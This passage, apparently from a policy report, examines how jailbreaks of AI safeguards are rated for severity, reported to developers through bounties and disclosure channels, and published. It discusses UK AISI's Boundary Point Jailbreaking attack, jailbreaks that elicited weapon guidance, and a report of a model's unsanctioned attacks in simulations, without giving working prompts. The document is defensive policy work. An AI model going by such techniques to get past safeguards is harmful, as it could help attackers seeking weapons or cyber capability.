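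The developer could reasonably set a provisional level and begin repairs, and an outside tester could then repeat the assessment for anything that might be High or Critical. The tester should also check a sample of the jailbreaks rated zero for capability gain, because a mistaken zero ends the process. CAISI could do this under its existing agreements, though its small budget would limit how many cases it could take. UK AISI has more staff and experience of breaking safeguards, but it depends on companies and the US government for access to American models.

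The assessor also needs to publish some account of its verdict. CAISI's private verdict on Fable 5 may have helped to end the ban, but the next developer can't use it as a precedent because nobody released the reasoning. A short statement could give the four scores, the comparison tools and the date without describing the jailbreak.

### Biology

Anthropic designed the CJS scale for cybersecurity, and some of its rules would work badly for biological weapons. To measure capability gain in cybersecurity, testers can give several models the same code and see which ones find the flaw. Comparing the usefulness of models' laboratory advice is much harder, because the definitive test would require carrying out dangerous work.

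The scale also counts help that is useful only to novices as a smaller gain than help that experts can use. In biology, novices may be the main concern, because there are many more of them and a little reliable guidance might get some of them past a stage where they would otherwise fail. A narrow jailbreak could also be disastrous if it covered the one step an attacker was missing, although the assessor could raise the level in that case.

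Timing is also a problem. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Biological attacks take longer to prepare, so by the time anyone saw the damage, the attacker would have had the model's help for months. Defenders also can't distribute a cure the way a software company distributes a patch. A biological scale would have to rate a jailbreak by the harm that the model's answers could make possible, and require a response before any sign of an attack.

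The CNAS axes carry over more easily because they aren't tied to software. The universality axis explicitly covers several fields, and the unlocks axis measures how severe the harm could be. But deciding whether an answer contained a missing step or only textbook science would still take expert knowledge, and outsiders would find that judgement harder to check. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that Anthropic's reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks is open, while its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is restricted.

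### Changes since July

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models. Such tests measure a model's capabilities and don't rate the seriousness of a particular jailbreak.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed a shared scale for rating jailbreak severity, in the style of CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's July draft, so the proposal looks like a development of the same idea. The forum's backing makes it more likely that ratings will be comparable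 across companies.

It is less likely to settle who should assign those ratings. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are also planning a standards body, which would operate without government oversight and could start by early 2027. The body could have one company's experts check another company's ratings. But the government that issued the June directive did not trust a developer's assessment of its own product, and officials may be no more willing to accept an assessment from a group of developers.

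## Reporting a flaw to the developer

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, could tell Anthropic directly about the Fable 5 technique that Amazon's researchers had found. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such connection to the developer. In August 2026 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argued in AI Frontiers that these people often have nowhere safe to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to adopt the reporting practices that software companies established decades ago.

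### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company has a limited time to repair it, and the researcher can then publish. The private period gives users a chance to get a patch before criminals learn about the flaw, and the deadline discourages the company from ignoring the report. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets such deadlines for flaws the company finds in other organisations' software. Anthropic normally aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, or once a patch is out.

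Companies often build on the same code, so one flaw may affect many products. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled such cases since 1988. It receives a report, contacts the affected companies, helps arrange repairs and then publishes an advisory. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre runs a reporting platform called VINCE and can give a flaw a CVE number, which is a shared public identifier. Because no single company controls the finding, none can keep it secret indefinitely.

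### How jailbreaks differ

A software flaw can often be fixed completely, but a jailbreak may keep working in a slightly different form after a repair. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that flaws in machine-learning models therefore need their own reporting process, which they called coordinated flaw disclosure.

Many jailbreaks also work only some of the time, so one screenshot is little evidence of how serious the problem is. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), a proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, recommends that reports state how often relevant prompts produce the harmful output. For example, a researcher might report 14 successes in 20 attempts. The developer could then repeat the test after a repair. Even 20 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%, so a dangerous jailbreak needs a retest with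 more attempts.

A technique that works on one company's model will often work on others. The disclosure newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) described universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than bugs in one vendor's product. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a conscientious researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations and could spend a day or more filling in their forms.

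The evidence may be dangerous too. Researchers can demonstrate many software flaws harmlessly, for instance by opening a test file that should have been off limits. But to demonstrate that a jailbreak defeats a biological safeguard, they may have to show an answer that the safeguard should have withheld, and that answer stays dangerous after the developer fixes the jailbreak. Few people should see such a report, even though a dozen companies may need to know about the technique.

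Most bad answers from a chatbot don't call for this much care. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the independent evaluator Transluce gives developers advance notice of universal jailbreaks and of severe weaknesses in cyber or biological safeguards, as it would for a security flaw, but classes most other problems with a model's behaviour as "behavioral flaws". The policy's definition of a security flaw also requires a specific and feasible technical fix, a condition that fits jailbreaks poorly.

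### Routes to the developer

How easily a tester can report a jailbreak depends mostly on their relationship with the company.

| Who reports | Route | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Government tester | Direct contact with technical staff under a voluntary agreement | The developer decides what to fix and when |
| Contracted tester | Contacts at the company | The developer may dispute the severity, and sets the timetable |
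| Outside researcher in a private bounty | The bounty's reporting platform | Confidentiality terms may forbid telling anyone else |
| Other outside researcher | An open programme, email address or feedback button, if there is one | There may be no reply and no clear legal protection |

UK AISI has the best of these reporting routes, as its regular contact with OpenAI's technical staff in 2025 showed. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, but Gleave says the companies contest its severity ratings and don't guarantee that they will act on its findings.

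Outsiders can get a much worse response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, at the company's address for reporting problems with its models. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, and the company may have acted on it without saying so, but a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the danger remains.

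### The British advice of 2025

In September 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *From bugs to bypasses*, which gives advice on receiving such reports. They started from NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a guide for organisations on receiving reports of ordinary security flaws. Professional Security reports that they also drew on UK AISI's own safeguard tests and its judging of a Gray Swan red-teaming contest. The advice covers bounty and disclosure programmes for "safeguard bypasses", their term for jailbreaks and similar techniques.

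Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles for a disclosure programme. A developer should define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success. It should review its own safeguards and address the weaknesses it finds before opening the programme. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing an attack.

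The two agencies expected such programmes to keep safeguards effective after release and to draw more security researchers into the field. But they warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They also left several of the hardest problems open, including how to handle attacks that transfer between models, how to judge severity and how public a programme should be.

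### What vendors' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. They took the vendors from product lists by the market-research company Gartner, then looked for disclosure policies on bug bounty platforms, in standard security files on websites and through web searches. They found policies for 168 vendors. The other 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw.

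Only 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI-related flaws. Piao and colleagues coded the relevant passages by hand and counted which types of flaw each policy accepted or excluded. Two of them independently labelled a random sample of 100 passages to check the coding, and their labels agreed closely.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
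| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The study reports a 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks, but this counts only the 11 vendors that mentioned them. The 3 that accepted them are about 1% of the whole sample. The share that would accept a report is probably higher, because some vendors may take jailbreaks under general terms and ten ran private programmes whose rules the researchers couldn't see. Many of the vendors also build applications on other companies' models and could do little about a jailbreak except pass it on.

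Vendors were most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. A jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon usually harms people other than the vendor and its customers, so a programme designed to protect those two groups can easily leave it out. The data end in August 2025, before the most important changes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Bounties for biology and cybersecurity

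OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through private programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first participant to find a single prompt that made the model answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get the model to answer all ten with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Safety Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but cut the questions to five. Both programmes accepted applications for a limited period and covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" with a non-disclosure agreement.

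In July 2026, OpenAI replaced these temporary contests with an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers can now apply at any time but must still sign an NDA. The company pays more for the worst conventional security flaws. From November, an exceptional critical finding could earn more than three times the biology reward, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

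OpenAI (2026) also launched a public bounty for safety problems in March. It accepts attacks that hijack a user's agent if they work at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks and directs interested researchers to the private campaigns.

Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty programme offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants attacked classifiers the company had not yet released. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that participation was by invitation so that staff could respond quickly. A successor programme for Claude Opus 4 began that May, and Anthropic also started accepting reports of universal biological jailbreaks seen on social media and other public sites.

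When Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic opened a separate programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as unusually transparent, though the programme pays nothing.

| | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's weapons bounty | Anthropic's cyber programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
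| Top reward | $50,000 | $25,000 in 2025 | None |
| Confidentiality | NDA | No disclosure without consent, even after a repair | No NDA, but researchers must coordinate the timing of publication |
| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

### The criticism

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the bounty programs' NDAs, which have no end date and don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. An ordinary embargo ends after a few months and allows private warnings to other affected companies in the meantime. A researcher who won't accept the NDA may instead publish the jailbreak on social media, where criminals can use it before any developer has fixed the weakness.

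They also criticise developers for grading reports themselves, often against criteria that participants can't see. Legal liability may give companies a further reason to play down or ignore a report, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue for negligence. The incentive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that any company has ignored a report because of it.

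Both critics have experienced the problem themselves, so they also have an interest in better terms for testers. They exaggerate when they say that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its general security bounty, but the May 2026 version of its policy lists an email address for reporting them. For flaws within the bounty's scope, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow the rules. It is unclear whether either promise covers jailbreaks sent to that email address.

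In the same policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, so researchers who report flaws to Anthropic get weaker terms than Anthropic gives itself when it reports flaws in other people's software.

### The developers' reasons

Google has made the fullest case against treating jailbreaks as ordinary bugs. As Piao and colleagues report, it says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible, and that the risk of abuse is often inherent in a product's features. Google told researchers that solving the problem takes long-term work across several disciplines. It prefers to receive reports through tools inside its products.

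The point about the user's own session makes sense for a bounty that protects accounts, since people who jailbreak their own chat haven't broken into anyone else's. It doesn't apply to jailbreaks that help someone make weapons, because the harm happens outside the chat. Google is right that nobody knows how to prevent jailbreaks in general, but a developer can block a particular technique, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

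They also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint, but neither option has a place to describe the method behind a universal jailbreak, and neither guarantees a response. Piao and colleagues nevertheless count Google among the nine vendors that most actively support AI flaw reports, because it clearly defines and rewards many other kinds of report, including those about security flaws.

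OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit bug bounties because the company can't fix them directly, though its biology bounty shows that it makes an exception when the possible harm is severe enough. Other vendors told researchers that such flaws are hard to reproduce or have no measurable effect on security. The volume of reports is also a problem, since millions of people can make a chatbot say something rude, and staff who sort through those reports have less time for serious ones.

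Confidentiality also has a good justification. If a participant published a working biological jailbreak before the developer fixed it, others could use it immediately. This might explain why Anthropic's terms are stricter for biology than for cybersecurity, where defenders can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model has revealed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference is due more to the pressure on Anthropic after the Fable 5 ban. Either way, the danger justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, and perhaps delaying any announcement, but not permanently banning participants from saying that a flaw existed or privately warning another developer.

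### Narrower contracts and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. Researchers could notify governments and any other developer whose model is vulnerable. Bounties would run all year and cover cyber and weapons risks. Developers would publish their grading criteria, and an independent expert could hear appeals. A company could make most of these changes by rewriting its contracts.

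Their longer-term proposal is a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software flaws. It would verify researchers' identities, grade their reports and alert all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to fix the flaw and would jointly fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would then help the researcher publish, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

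A researcher would then need to submit only one report, and no developer would control the grade alone. But the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It would also depend on developers to pay for it and act on its warnings. A deadline would help little with open-weight models, because people who have already downloaded one can keep using the vulnerable version.

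### FLARE-AI

Researchers from several universities and other organisations released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, on 1 July 2026. It already provides part of what a clearinghouse would need. Their paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), surveys 12 existing reporting systems and draws on feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations. The problems it identifies include channels that are hard to find and forms that collect different information.

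FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. The reporter answers a few questions that classify the problem, and the system then shows only the fields that apply. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests a list of recipients, which the reporter can change. If the report goes to VINCE, specialists at CERT/CC and its parent institute review it and can arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

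The system asks at the start about child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess, and directs people to the authorities instead of accepting the material. The launch announcement describes no comparable step for instructions on making weapons. Sending such instructions to a long list of recipients would be a mistake, so a report involving biological weapons would need a version that explains the technique without including the dangerous answers.

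### Legal protection for testers

Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's usage policy, even if the tester intends to report the flaw. The developer could close the tester's account or, in principle, take them to court. Longpre and colleagues therefore want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. In return, testers would avoid harming real users or systems, protect people's privacy and give the developer a chance to fix a flaw before publishing it.

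Some companies already offer such a promise for conventional security research. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour terms in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. But these terms may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak if the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. A useful safe harbour would explicitly cover jailbreak research and specify whether testers can keep their accounts, since the developer's monitoring will probably flag them long before they have anything to report.

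US state legislation is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Disclose.io, a project on legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). All ten regulate developers, but none contains a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work. One Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". To comply, a developer might reasonably block anything that looks like an attack, including legitimate research.

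### What has been adopted

Developers have adopted some of these proposals, mostly those that let them keep control. OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent a few weeks before Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for year-round programmes. Anthropic's cyber programme goes further because it is open to anyone and allows reports to other companies, but it began with a single model. Neither company appears to have narrowed the confidentiality terms of its biology bounty since the essay came out. There has been more progress on a shared severity scale, which the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November.

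Independent evaluators have begun to set rules for themselves. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires them to publish and follow a disclosure policy, and Transluce wrote its policy to meet that requirement. Developers can learn from such a policy what to expect from the evaluator, but it can't make them respond.

FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports directly. Longpre said in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (Myers) that the proposal would remain "just a framework on paper" unless companies changed their policies and researchers started using the tools. The team was also discussing a pilot of a Disclosure Coordination Center, its version of a clearinghouse.

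The US government has also ordered a clearinghouse, but for software vulnerabilities. The June 2026 executive order told the Treasury and other agencies to form it by 2 July, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) describes its role as coordinating the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. That remit could cover a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but it doesn't mention the jailbreak itself. Carnegie Mellon University suggests that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could feed reports into the federal system, so jailbreak reports could reach the government if officials chose to accept them.

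## Who should publish what

Once a developer knows about a jailbreak, the developer and the tester have to decide what to tell others. Customers and officials want to know how far they can rely on the product, and other developers want to know whether their own products share the weakness, but attackers will also read whatever is published. The parts of a finding carry different risks, so the tester can publish some and hold back others.

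### The parts of a finding

| Part | Who gains most | When publication makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Customers, officials, and rival developers who can check their own products | At launch, or soon after the developer learns of it |
| The effort it took | Customers and officials comparing products; attackers, if the figure is low and the flaw still works | After the repair |
| The class of weakness | Rival developers and researchers; skilled attackers looking for a place to start | After a private warning to affected developers |
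| The general method | Researchers working on defences; skilled attackers | After the repair, if it is hard to rebuild the attack from the description |
| The working prompts | Attackers of every skill level; testers checking a repair | Never in public while they work anywhere; privately, to developers and auditors |
| The harmful outputs | Attackers | Never, if they could help someone make a weapon |
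| The repair | Rival developers and customers; attackers, if the description is detailed | After a retest |

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, had to decide what to publish when it tested eight open-weight models against known jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that merely documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to exploit it. Reporting that a flaw exists is documentation, and attackers learn little from it, since the AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Publishing a working prompt reduces the effort to copying and pasting. Most of the disagreement is about publishing the general method, which lies somewhere in between.

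Figures for the effort spent attacking a safeguard are fairly safe to publish once the flaw is fixed, but readers can easily misunderstand them. Davies and colleagues report that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated attack, cost about $330 to run against Anthropic's classifiers. The institute had spent months developing it. Readers need both facts, because the $330 alone would make the classifiers look flimsy and the months alone would hide how cheaply someone with the finished method could attack. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks, which shows how hard the company looked but not how long an attacker would need.

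### Anonymous trends and named reports

UK AISI has never published everything it finds. It releases only a selection of its results, under the policy set out in its February 2024 *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It leaves out proprietary information and anything sensitive for national security, and it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate a test.

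The AI Security Institute's first results, in May 2024, covered five models under the names red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Readers did not know the models' real names or whether the institute had tested the latest versions, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 also left out the names. The institute wrote that it wanted to show broad trends rather than compare particular models or developers.

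The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency and public trust as reasons for publishing the trends, but leaving the systems unnamed limits both. The institute reported that some systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took experts many hours. An official choosing a model for a public agency learns from this that the choice matters, but not which model to choose. But Davies, who works on the institute's Red Team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and if the systems were named, readers would quickly use two rough measurements to rank two companies.

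UK AISI publishes reports on named models. Early in 2026 the business magazine Raconteur counted two detailed ones, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both from late 2024. Several more have followed. The institute's list of publications for 2026 includes reports on the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. These reports mostly cover a model's capabilities or behaviour, and the institute publishes much less about how well a named product's safeguards hold. Beaumont, then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, but he did not break the total down by company, severity or time to repair.

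CAISI has been more open about a Chinese model's safeguards than about Fable 5's. Its public assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, covers the model's capabilities, security and safeguards and compares it with earlier American and Chinese models. Its favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards reached the public only through Anthropic. This may be partly because GLM-5.2 is an open model, which CAISI could test without Z.ai's cooperation and without risking its access. But CAISI also assesses international competition, and it will be more convincing if it publishes similar detail about American products.

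### Who controls the wording

Most public information about government tests of named safeguards comes from the developers' system cards, where the developer decides how much space a finding gets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, for example, covers the cyber capability evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI on a single page.

A developer's summary can leave out important qualifications, as Anthropic's summary of UK AISI's work on Fable 5 did. But Anthropic also printed the institute's full statement in the system card, so readers could find the qualifications there. Printing the tester's own words takes half a page and makes it much harder for the developer to slant the findings.

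It is unclear whether a developer can veto what UK AISI publishes in its own name. According to the institute's early account of its methods, staff write and approve a draft report before they receive a model, setting out the tests, the scoring and the kinds of headline statement to expect. This gives a company that dislikes the result less scope to argue about how to present it, but does not determine whether the public will see the report. The institute also said in that account that it was still working out how much to share so that people could trust its results without learning its full methods.

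MLCommons' written rules for its benchmark cover advance notice to the companies, when a company may decline publication, and whether to name the systems left out. All eight models in the 2026 benchmark had open weights, so a developer could have blocked publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking. None did. Government testers of closed models can't copy this rule directly, because the developer could refuse access next time. They could still agree with the developer before testing that it may correct errors and ask for dangerous details to be removed, but may not suppress the result.

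### What academics release

Academic papers vary more than government reports in what they publish. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defences, releases its attack prompts and requires anyone who submits results to do the same. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends this policy, arguing that the code for most jailbreaks is already public and that developers can train models on published jailbreaks to resist them. The JailbreakBench team shared its prompts and results with leading AI companies before publishing. The first argument is convincing for old attacks, but it doesn't apply to a new attack that works on the best-protected products.

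*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that develop over several turns of conversation, is more cautious about publishing prompts. It describes the successful strategies in general terms, withholds the exact wording and offers the full material to researchers on request. But the author did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, whose models the study attacked, because the strategies were already well known. That reasoning is weaker, because a company may know about a type of attack without knowing that it works on the current version of its product.

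Maple and colleagues give the fullest explanation of what they held back. They published an overall grade for each model, along with results for each type of harm and each type of attack averaged over all eight models. They withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the jailbreaks. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the complete records under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attacks.

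They also withheld each model's results for each type of harm, partly because the figures weren't accurate enough. On average, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, an increase of 7.6 percentage points. But the benchmark had only 24 original requests for each type of harm. If a model gave unsafe answers to 19% of 24 independent requests, the 95% margin of error would be

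1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81 / 24) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percentage points, about twice the average increase. The team applied 11 jailbreaks to each request, which yields more answers, but the answers to 11 versions of one request aren't independent. Even if they were, the margin would be about 5 points, and the automated graders added errors of their own. A published ranking could therefore have put a safer model below a more dangerous one. Maple and colleagues adopted the rule that such sensitive results should appear only with margins of error. UK AISI's comparisons of attack times, which often rest on one search per model, would not meet that standard either.

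### The decision to publish Boundary Point Jailbreaking

UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking on 17 February 2026, at least six weeks after telling Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack on their products. Both companies reproduced the attack with the institute's help and began working on defences.

The institute named both companies and published its success rates, the cost of each attack and a general account of the method. It withheld important details of the algorithm, the code and the text that defeated the two products. The paper includes one example attack, but the team developed it against a simple test classifier.

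Davies and colleagues checked that they had withheld enough by watching experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper. The engineers would have needed substantial further research to succeed. This test is more reliable than the researchers' own judgement, because people who know a method well can't easily tell what a stranger would find hard. The testing company Trajectory Labs later tried the method on safeguards like Fable 5's and found no universal jailbreak, which also suggests that the paper withheld enough. But Anthropic had strengthened its defences by then, so the missing details may not have been the main obstacle.

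The result of such a check can also go out of date. AI agents are now much better at research and programming than they were in February, and may be able to fill gaps that stopped the engineers. In October, UK AISI tested whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. Developers restrict access to some of these tools, which achieves little if an agent can rebuild them from the papers.

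Davies and colleagues gave three reasons for publishing:

- The attack exploits a basic property of classifiers, so no patch would remove it, and people who use classifiers for other purposes should know about it too.
- The main idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers were probably already exploring it.
- The results led to a practical recommendation, which was to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

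The third reason is the most persuasive, because defenders could act on it immediately. The second is hard to check, since attackers don't disclose what they are exploring. The first could support either publishing or withholding. If no complete repair is coming, waiting for one would mean never publishing, but the published information would also stay useful to attackers for longer.

The decision seems to have provoked little public criticism, but the paper mentions advance notice only to the companies whose products the institute had attacked. Any other developer with similar classifiers may have learned of the weakness on the same day as would-be attackers. Warning those developers confidentially would have taken little effort, although each extra recipient raises the risk of a leak.

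UK AISI's compromise gave outsiders enough to understand the weakness, and apparently too little to exploit it quickly. The institute could also have withheld the method, announcing only that an automated attack had defeated two leading classifiers and urging developers to monitor patterns of use. Anthropic and OpenAI could have confirmed the result, as they did for the published version. But other researchers could not have judged whether the attack relied on a general weakness or on a peculiarity of the two products, and a developer might have been slow to pay for new monitoring because of an announcement alone. The compromise looks like the right choice for February, though a similar paper today would need a stricter check, with AI agents helping the engineers.

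### The case for openness

Without publication, outsiders find it hard to judge a developer's claims. Davies describes a confusing picture in which social media posts make every model look easy to break, some company papers make the same models look very hard to break, and academic work reaches mixed conclusions. Safeguards are much stronger on some subjects than on others, so a named result that specified the subject, the effort and the date would clear up much of the confusion.

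Developers also have reasons to play down their failures. In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want regular statistics on jailbreaks and repair times. These would barely help attackers, but officials could use them to check whether companies make repairs as quickly as they promise.

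Publication can improve defences as well, since other developers can copy a design like that of Anthropic's newer classifiers without seeing a working prompt.

Finally, secrecy may not last, because researchers who feel that a company has ignored or threatened them sometimes publish everything at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher's recent release of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning. An agreed publication date gives such researchers a reason to wait.

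### The case for restraint

Because nobody can take back a publication, Maple and colleagues judged each release by the worst harm it could realistically cause, not by the harm they expected. They considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the content had any lawful use, and how sophisticated the likely attackers were. They also asked whether attackers lacked information or materials. A jailbreak does little to help someone who knows how to make a weapon but can't get the ingredients, though it could greatly help someone who lacks specialist knowledge.

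Maple and colleagues describe different publication policies for two very serious harms. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models, because the worst outcome is catastrophic and depends on specialist knowledge. They were at first equally wary about child sexual exploitation, since the content has no lawful use. But child-safety experts told them that organisations responding to such abuse could use results for individual models, so MLCommons plans to publish those results once they are accurate enough. The decision therefore depends on whether anyone can use the information to prevent the harm, as well as on how severe the harm is.

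Slow repairs are another reason to hold back. A short embargo works for software flaws that a company can fix completely, but a jailbreak may still work after the embargo ends. No embargo is long enough to protect copies of an open-weight model that are already in circulation.

Attackers copy jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. Such attackers may not be able to invent a new attack, but could use a published one.

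Publishing the prompts also makes later tests less reliable. Supporters of JailbreakBench see training on published jailbreaks as a benefit. Maple and colleagues worry that developers will train on a benchmark's prompts and get better scores without making their models more robust. Both can be right. Training a model on 1,000 published jailbreaks will teach it to block those and perhaps some similar ones, but testing it on the same 1,000 will exaggerate the improvement. Testers can keep one set of prompts secret for measurement and publish old ones for training, provided the old ones no longer work on anything dangerous.

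Government testers also depend on voluntary agreements for access, and a company that expects embarrassing headlines may share less or stop cooperating. Testers anonymise results partly to avoid this. Britain's temporary loss of access in September 2026 shows how fragile such arrangements are, but the known cause was a request from the White House, not anything UK AISI had published. If an institute gives up too much to keep its access, the public pays for tests but can't find out how well the products did.

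### Dividing the work

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would do much of the publishing. Developers would keep exchanging jailbreak data privately through the Frontier Model Forum, which has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, and would publicly report how much they use that channel.

MLCommons takes a different approach, in which a consortium that includes developers publishes standard grades and lets auditors inspect the evidence. Its members know the technology well but have an interest in how their products look, so access for outside auditors matters. JailbreakBench relies more on open science, where anyone can rerun an attack. This suits academics working on open models and older jailbreaks.

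Until a clearinghouse exists, it makes sense for each fact to be published by whoever knows it best and has the least reason to distort it. Government institutes can report, in their own words, that a flaw exists and how much effort it took to find. Developers can describe the repair and its effect on legitimate users, because only they have the data. Academics can study the general weakness on open models, where other teams can check the work. When an institute has invented a new method that defeats several companies' products, as UK AISI did, it will usually have to publish the general account itself, because nobody else has seen enough to write it.

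### A jailbreak two weeks before launch

Suppose a government tester finds a universal jailbreak for a new model's biological safeguards two weeks before launch. Finding it took one expert nine hours. The tester tells the developer that day, then discovers that the technique also works on a second company's product and warns that company privately.

The developer has a repair ready after eight days. The original attack now fails, but in the few days left the tester finds a variation that sometimes works. The developer decides to launch anyway, with closer monitoring of accounts that trigger its classifiers, and completes the repair five weeks later. The second company takes a little longer. The parties could publish as follows:

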